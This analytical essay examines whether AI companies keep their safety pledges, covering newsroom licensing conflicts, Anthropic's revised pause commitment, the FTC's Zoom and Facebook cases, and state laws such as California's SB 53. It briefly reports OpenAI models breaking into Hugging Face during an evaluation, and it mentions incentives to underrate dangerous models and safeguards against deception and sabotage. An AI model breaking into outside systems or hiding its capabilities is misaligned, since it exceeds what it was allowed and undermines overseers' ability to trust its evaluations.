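Many of the newsrooms that cover these pledges also do business with the companies. OpenAI has paid to use articles from the *Financial Times*, TIME, Vox Media, the *Washington Post*, Condé Nast (the owner of *WIRED*) and News Corp (the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*). The News Corp deal reportedly could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* has been suing OpenAI since December 2023 for copying its articles, and The Intercept has been suing it since February 2024. Some news owners also have ties to AI companies. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the *Post*, which disclosed this in its story about Google. Marc Benioff, who owns TIME, runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic.

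Licence fees from an AI company give a publisher a reason to be lenient, as carmakers' advertising did, while suing the company gives it a reason to be harsh. The company can then dismiss the publisher's stories as part of the lawsuit, and fewer readers may believe them even when they are accurate.

The best-known stories don't show much leniency toward OpenAI from outlets that have licensing deals with it. Vox published its second article on OpenAI's exit agreements on May 22, 2024, a week before Vox Media announced its deal, so the two companies were presumably negotiating at the time. The *Financial Times* reported on OpenAI's shorter safety testing about a year after signing its own deal. But a big exclusive is the kind of story an editor is least likely to drop for commercial reasons. Any favouritism would more likely affect routine decisions that leave no trace, such as whether to check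 six months later if a promise still stands.

Nobody seems to have measured whether publishers' licensing deals with AI companies affect their coverage of those companies. The best-known study of who shapes AI coverage, from Oxford's Reuters Institute, predates the deals. Researchers there examined 760 British news articles in 2018 and found that industry products and announcements were the subject of nearly 60%. That would fit a press that mostly reports changes to pledges when companies announce them. The deals' effect could be tested because publishers signed them at different times. Researchers could compare each outlet's coverage before and after its deal with that of outlets that had not signed, using events every outlet was free to cover, such as the release of a revised safety framework.

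### The case for revising a pledge openly

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to view it more favorably. They compare three choices the company had. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which by its own account would have let others overtake it and ended its influence on safety. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause to avoid pausing, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little danger. The third choice was to drop the pledge, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third because they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a commitment it won't follow.

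Other arguments support this view. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on companies' safety frameworks when they wrote their rules, and a promise that no one inside the company still believes misleads them about what companies already do. An impossible pledge also encourages bad measurement. If declaring a model dangerous forces a company to stop, its staff have a reason to rate the model just below that level. Anthropic made this argument about its old policy, and its difficulty in ruling out that a model had reached the researcher threshold suggests that the problem was real.

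However, a pledge is only useful if the company keeps it when doing so becomes inconvenient. Anthropic benefited from its promise for more than two years, in reputation and probably in recruitment, and dropped it before ever having to stop training. Williams and Freund concede that a pause would have credibly signalled that the risks were serious and might have pushed governments to act. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, which is a reason to prefer candour now but also to question whether it would keep its next promise.

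Google and OpenAI can't easily claim to have been open about retreating from their pledges. Google never explained why it removed the weapons list, and OpenAI never announced that it had missed its computing target. Anthropic has the strongest claim of the three, since it published both versions of its pledge, a full explanation and a record of later changes. But openness doesn't make the new version good, and Anthropic's new promises to delay a model depend on its own assessment of its rivals, which outsiders can't check.

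Anthropic could have kept more of the old pledge's value without giving up much. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum budget or staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before the company releases any model above a set capability level. Anthropic could also have given several months' notice, so that the old rule still covered models already in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company better than its rivals but still inadequate, and lists METR's questions about the method behind its risk reporting. Reporters can easily check whether each Risk Report appears on time, but to judge whether its reasoning is sound, they will need outside evaluators who have seen the redacted parts.

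## When a broken promise reaches a regulator or a court

OpenAI and Anthropic faced no penalty when they loosened their safety policies, because a company can usually change a voluntary promise whenever it likes. It takes a bigger legal risk if it claims to be doing something that it isn't. Reporters often find these false claims first, and regulators or investors can then act on the reporting.

### False claims about a company's own conduct

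The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a test it set out in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A company need not describe its safety practices, but any description it gives has to be true.

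The test works best for claims about the present. If a company sincerely promises to do something by 2030 and later changes its mind, it deceived nobody when it made the promise. Courts also tend to treat phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead. Many AI pledges concern harm to people who never use the product, and it is hard to show that such a pledge influenced anyone's purchase.

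The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It normally negotiates a consent order, in which the company accepts rules for its future conduct, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks them. In the deterrence formula, P is therefore close to zero for a first deception and can be very large for a violation of the order.

Investors can sue too, but they have to show that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code. The judges reasoned that such a code expresses aspirations and does not assure anyone that all staff follow it. American law also protects predictions that come with suitable warnings, so Moderna included a standard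 warning in its patent pledge, which later helped the company in a London court case.

### Zoom's encryption

From at least June 2016, Zoom told customers that it protected video meetings with end-to-end encryption, meaning only the participants hold the keys to unscramble a call. The claim appeared on its website, in its guides for healthcare providers, and in the app when users hovered over a green padlock. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc*, Zoom gave the same answer to customers who wrote to ask about security.

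On March 31, 2020, with millions of people newly working from home, The Intercept (2020) reported that Zoom could decrypt the video and audio of its customers' meetings, despite claiming to use end-to-end encryption. The best evidence was Zoom's reply to the reporters. A spokesperson wrote that end-to-end encryption was "not possible" for video meetings and that Zoom used the phrase for the connection between its "end points", which apparently included its own servers. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told The Intercept that this could be a deceptive trade practice if consumers had chosen Zoom because of the claim.

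Within days Zoom apologised for "incorrectly suggesting" that its meetings could use end-to-end encryption. The apology did not explain exactly how the encryption worked, so researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab examined it. *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020) reported that Zoom used shorter keys than it advertised and sometimes sent them through servers in China. Zoom then promised to build real end-to-end encryption.

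In June 2020, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, said that only paying customers would get end-to-end encryption, so that the company could help the FBI investigate crimes committed on free calls. About 70,000 people signed petitions against this, and two senators criticised Zoom for not offering the encryption it had claimed to have. *Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure* (Grant, 2020) reports that Yuan reversed the decision on June 17. Zoom launched the feature for free and paid accounts on October 26, though hosts had to switch it on (Zoom, 2020).

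The FTC announced its settlement two weeks after that, on November 9. The order could not have prompted the new encryption, and it does not require Zoom to offer any. Under consumer law, it forbids Zoom to misrepresent its security and requires a security programme with independent assessments every two years. Zoom could still have complied if it had deleted the words "end-to-end" from its website and never built the encryption. Customers, researchers, reporters and politicians pressed for the encryption itself, and their pressure worked partly because businesses wanted it and rivals could offer it.

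The FTC's investigation of Zoom began before The Intercept's article. It had lasted more than a year when it ended, according to Law360's *FTC, Zoom Reach Deal To Settle Claims Over Security Failings* (2020). The investigation may have begun over a different fault that an independent researcher helped expose in 2019, a hidden program Zoom had installed on Mac computers to get around a security prompt. The article, and the members of Congress who called for an inquiry the following month, may then have led the FTC to add the encryption claims to the case. Public sources don't confirm either possibility.

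Zoom paid no fine, gave no refunds and admitted no fault under the deal, which the commissioners approved three to two. In his dissent (FTC, 2020), Rohit Chopra pointed out that Yuan's wealth had grown by almost $16 billion since March and argued that deception had helped the company grow. The majority replied that a court would probably not have granted more and that users needed protection immediately. Zoom's customers got some money from a private lawsuit, which the company settled for $85 million in 2021.

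The FTC's order against Zoom lasts 20 years, and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $43,280, according to the agency. If the FTC counted 1,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be about $43 million. Zoom therefore risks a much larger loss from a second false claim than it did from the first.

### Facebook's privacy order

Facebook was already under an FTC order when reporters exposed its best-known privacy failure. In November 2011 it had settled charges that it deceived users. For example, it allegedly let them restrict information to friends while apps those friends used could still collect it. Facebook paid nothing under the settlement, but it agreed to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and to accept outside assessments for 20 years. The order became final in 2012.

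In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook told the firm to delete the data, and regulators took no visible action. In March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published a former employee's account of the same episode, with an estimate that 50 million profiles were affected. Facebook later raised the estimate to as many as 87 million. Nine days after those stories, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating and cited the press reports in its statement.

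In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion FTC penalty, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The case is strong evidence that reporting can set off formal enforcement, because the FTC named the reporting as a reason for acting. But the FTC could seek that penalty only because it already had an order against Facebook to enforce. Investors were not alarmed, and Facebook's shares rose on the day newspapers reported the figure.

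Facebook also paid $100 million to settle an SEC case. The SEC alleged that Facebook had told investors that somebody might misuse its data when it had known since 2015 that somebody already had. It also alleged that Facebook had misled reporters asking about Cambridge Analytica by telling them it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. A company's false answer to a newspaper can therefore become part of a legal case, even if the newspaper can't disprove it at the time.

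The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's compliance during the years when, according to the FTC, the company was breaking the order. Chopra cited this in his Zoom dissent to question whether paid assessors prevent misconduct. He noted that independent researchers and journalists had often been the first to discover data failures, and argued that companies and assessors might take the assessments more seriously if those outsiders could read them.

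### Three state laws on AI safety frameworks

Consumer law is poorly suited to AI safety frameworks, which mostly concern what a company will do later and protect people other than its customers. Three states have made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. California's governor signed the first law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely copy it. The main duties in all three laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

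| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly independent audit |
| What counts as a breach | Not publishing, making a materially misleading statement, not reporting a serious incident, or not following its own framework | The same | The same, or not getting the audit |
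| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue | State attorney general only | State attorney general; no private suits | State attorney general only |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

The California entries come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and from California's penalty section. The New York entries come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the breaches, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier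 AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates.

In California and New York, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The laws do not set the thresholds themselves, so even xAI's lenient limit on dishonesty would meet the requirement to have one.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a violation in California. Amendments cut the state's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

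The same Californian amendments also reduced what reporters can learn. Developers would have published assessments of models they use only internally, but now they send the state confidential summaries instead. Both California and New York exempt reports of serious incidents from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and they need not report deception that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation and caused no known injuries, so the company probably did not have to report the break-in under this law.

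Illinois's audit requirement may be the most useful provision for reporters, because it would give the public a compliance check that the company did not write. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has followed the law's framework requirements. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

### The first accusation under California's law

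Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The watchdog group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such a model to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities, and that OpenAI released it without them.

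OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment.

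Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also noted that an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That ranking is suggestive, but a model could lead it without passing the level OpenAI had in mind.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the office does not appear to have announced any action since. If it did sue, good faith alone would not be a defense for OpenAI, because the law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general would still have to persuade a court that the Midas Project had correctly read the framework, which OpenAI wrote.

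OpenAI faced the allegation partly because it was cautious. It wrote in its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but it treated the model as High anyway. If it had decided that the model fell just short, the Midas Project would have had no breach to allege. Anthropic saw that its old pause commitment created the same incentive to underrate a model.

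Prosecutors have also turned to older laws. On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, warning that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), relies heavily on press reports and quotes a Reuters investigation based on unnamed sources. The officials told OpenAI to preserve documents, protect whistleblowers and stop a type of hacking test until it could run them responsibly. They did not accuse it of breaking a particular promise. They started from facts that reporters had already published, as did the Russian regulators who needed a scandal before they could act and the states now suing over Grok.

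Later that month OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, after lobbying against the law the year before, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Whatever the motive, a voluntary promise to behave better would probably have convinced few people so soon after the break-in.

### The lawsuit over company leaders' warnings

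Because private citizens cannot sue under SB 53, campaigners have used a broader California law against unfair business practices. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

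The plaintiffs have a hard case to win. Private parties suing under that law must show that they lost money or property, and judges may be reluctant to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to regulate lightly. The plaintiffs' legal theory also differs from the FTC's in the Zoom case. The FTC accused Zoom of claiming to be safer than it was, whereas these plaintiffs quote executives who said openly that their work was dangerous.

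If such quotations help plaintiffs win, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving these warnings. The press would then lose statements it has used to question companies, as Fortune did over Grok 4.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company can avoid liability for a broken promise by making a weaker one. Consumer law fully allows this, because a company that says nothing about its encryption deceives nobody. The state AI laws allow it in part, since a large developer must publish a framework on the listed subjects but can fill it with modest commitments and put the ambitious ones somewhere else. A cautious lawyer would suggest putting those in a document like Anthropic's non-binding safety roadmap.

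The timing makes it hard to blame the law for most of the retreat, however. Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied their frameworks to rivals' behaviour months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment about eight weeks after the law took effect, so liability may have contributed to that decision, though competition had been enough to make the other two change their frameworks. A better test would compare how often companies weakened their commitments before and after January 2026, and check whether developers too small for the law to cover behaved differently. There are probably too few of these developers for a clear answer.

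Research on pollution suggests that legal oversight can help companies keep voluntary commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Those that had were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Commitments made without an explicit threat of penalties were also more likely to be kept. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

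The first finding supports the state laws only weakly, because they create penalties but very little surveillance. No official in California routinely inspects developers' tests the way inspectors visit factories. Illinois's auditors will come closest to doing so. The second finding weakens the case for the laws, since it suggests that commitments made under threat are less sincere. But AI companies wrote their first frameworks without any such threat and weakened them anyway, so voluntary promises aren't reliable either.

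The plants in Short and Toffel's study chose whether to commit, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Air pollution rules also set standards that an inspector can check, whereas the two sides in a dispute such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex disagree about what the standard is.

A law could reduce the temptation to promise less by setting minimum standards for the content of a framework. California requires companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. A company can still weaken a commitment, but the state can fine it for hiding the change, and reporters no longer have to rely on the Internet Archive to notice.
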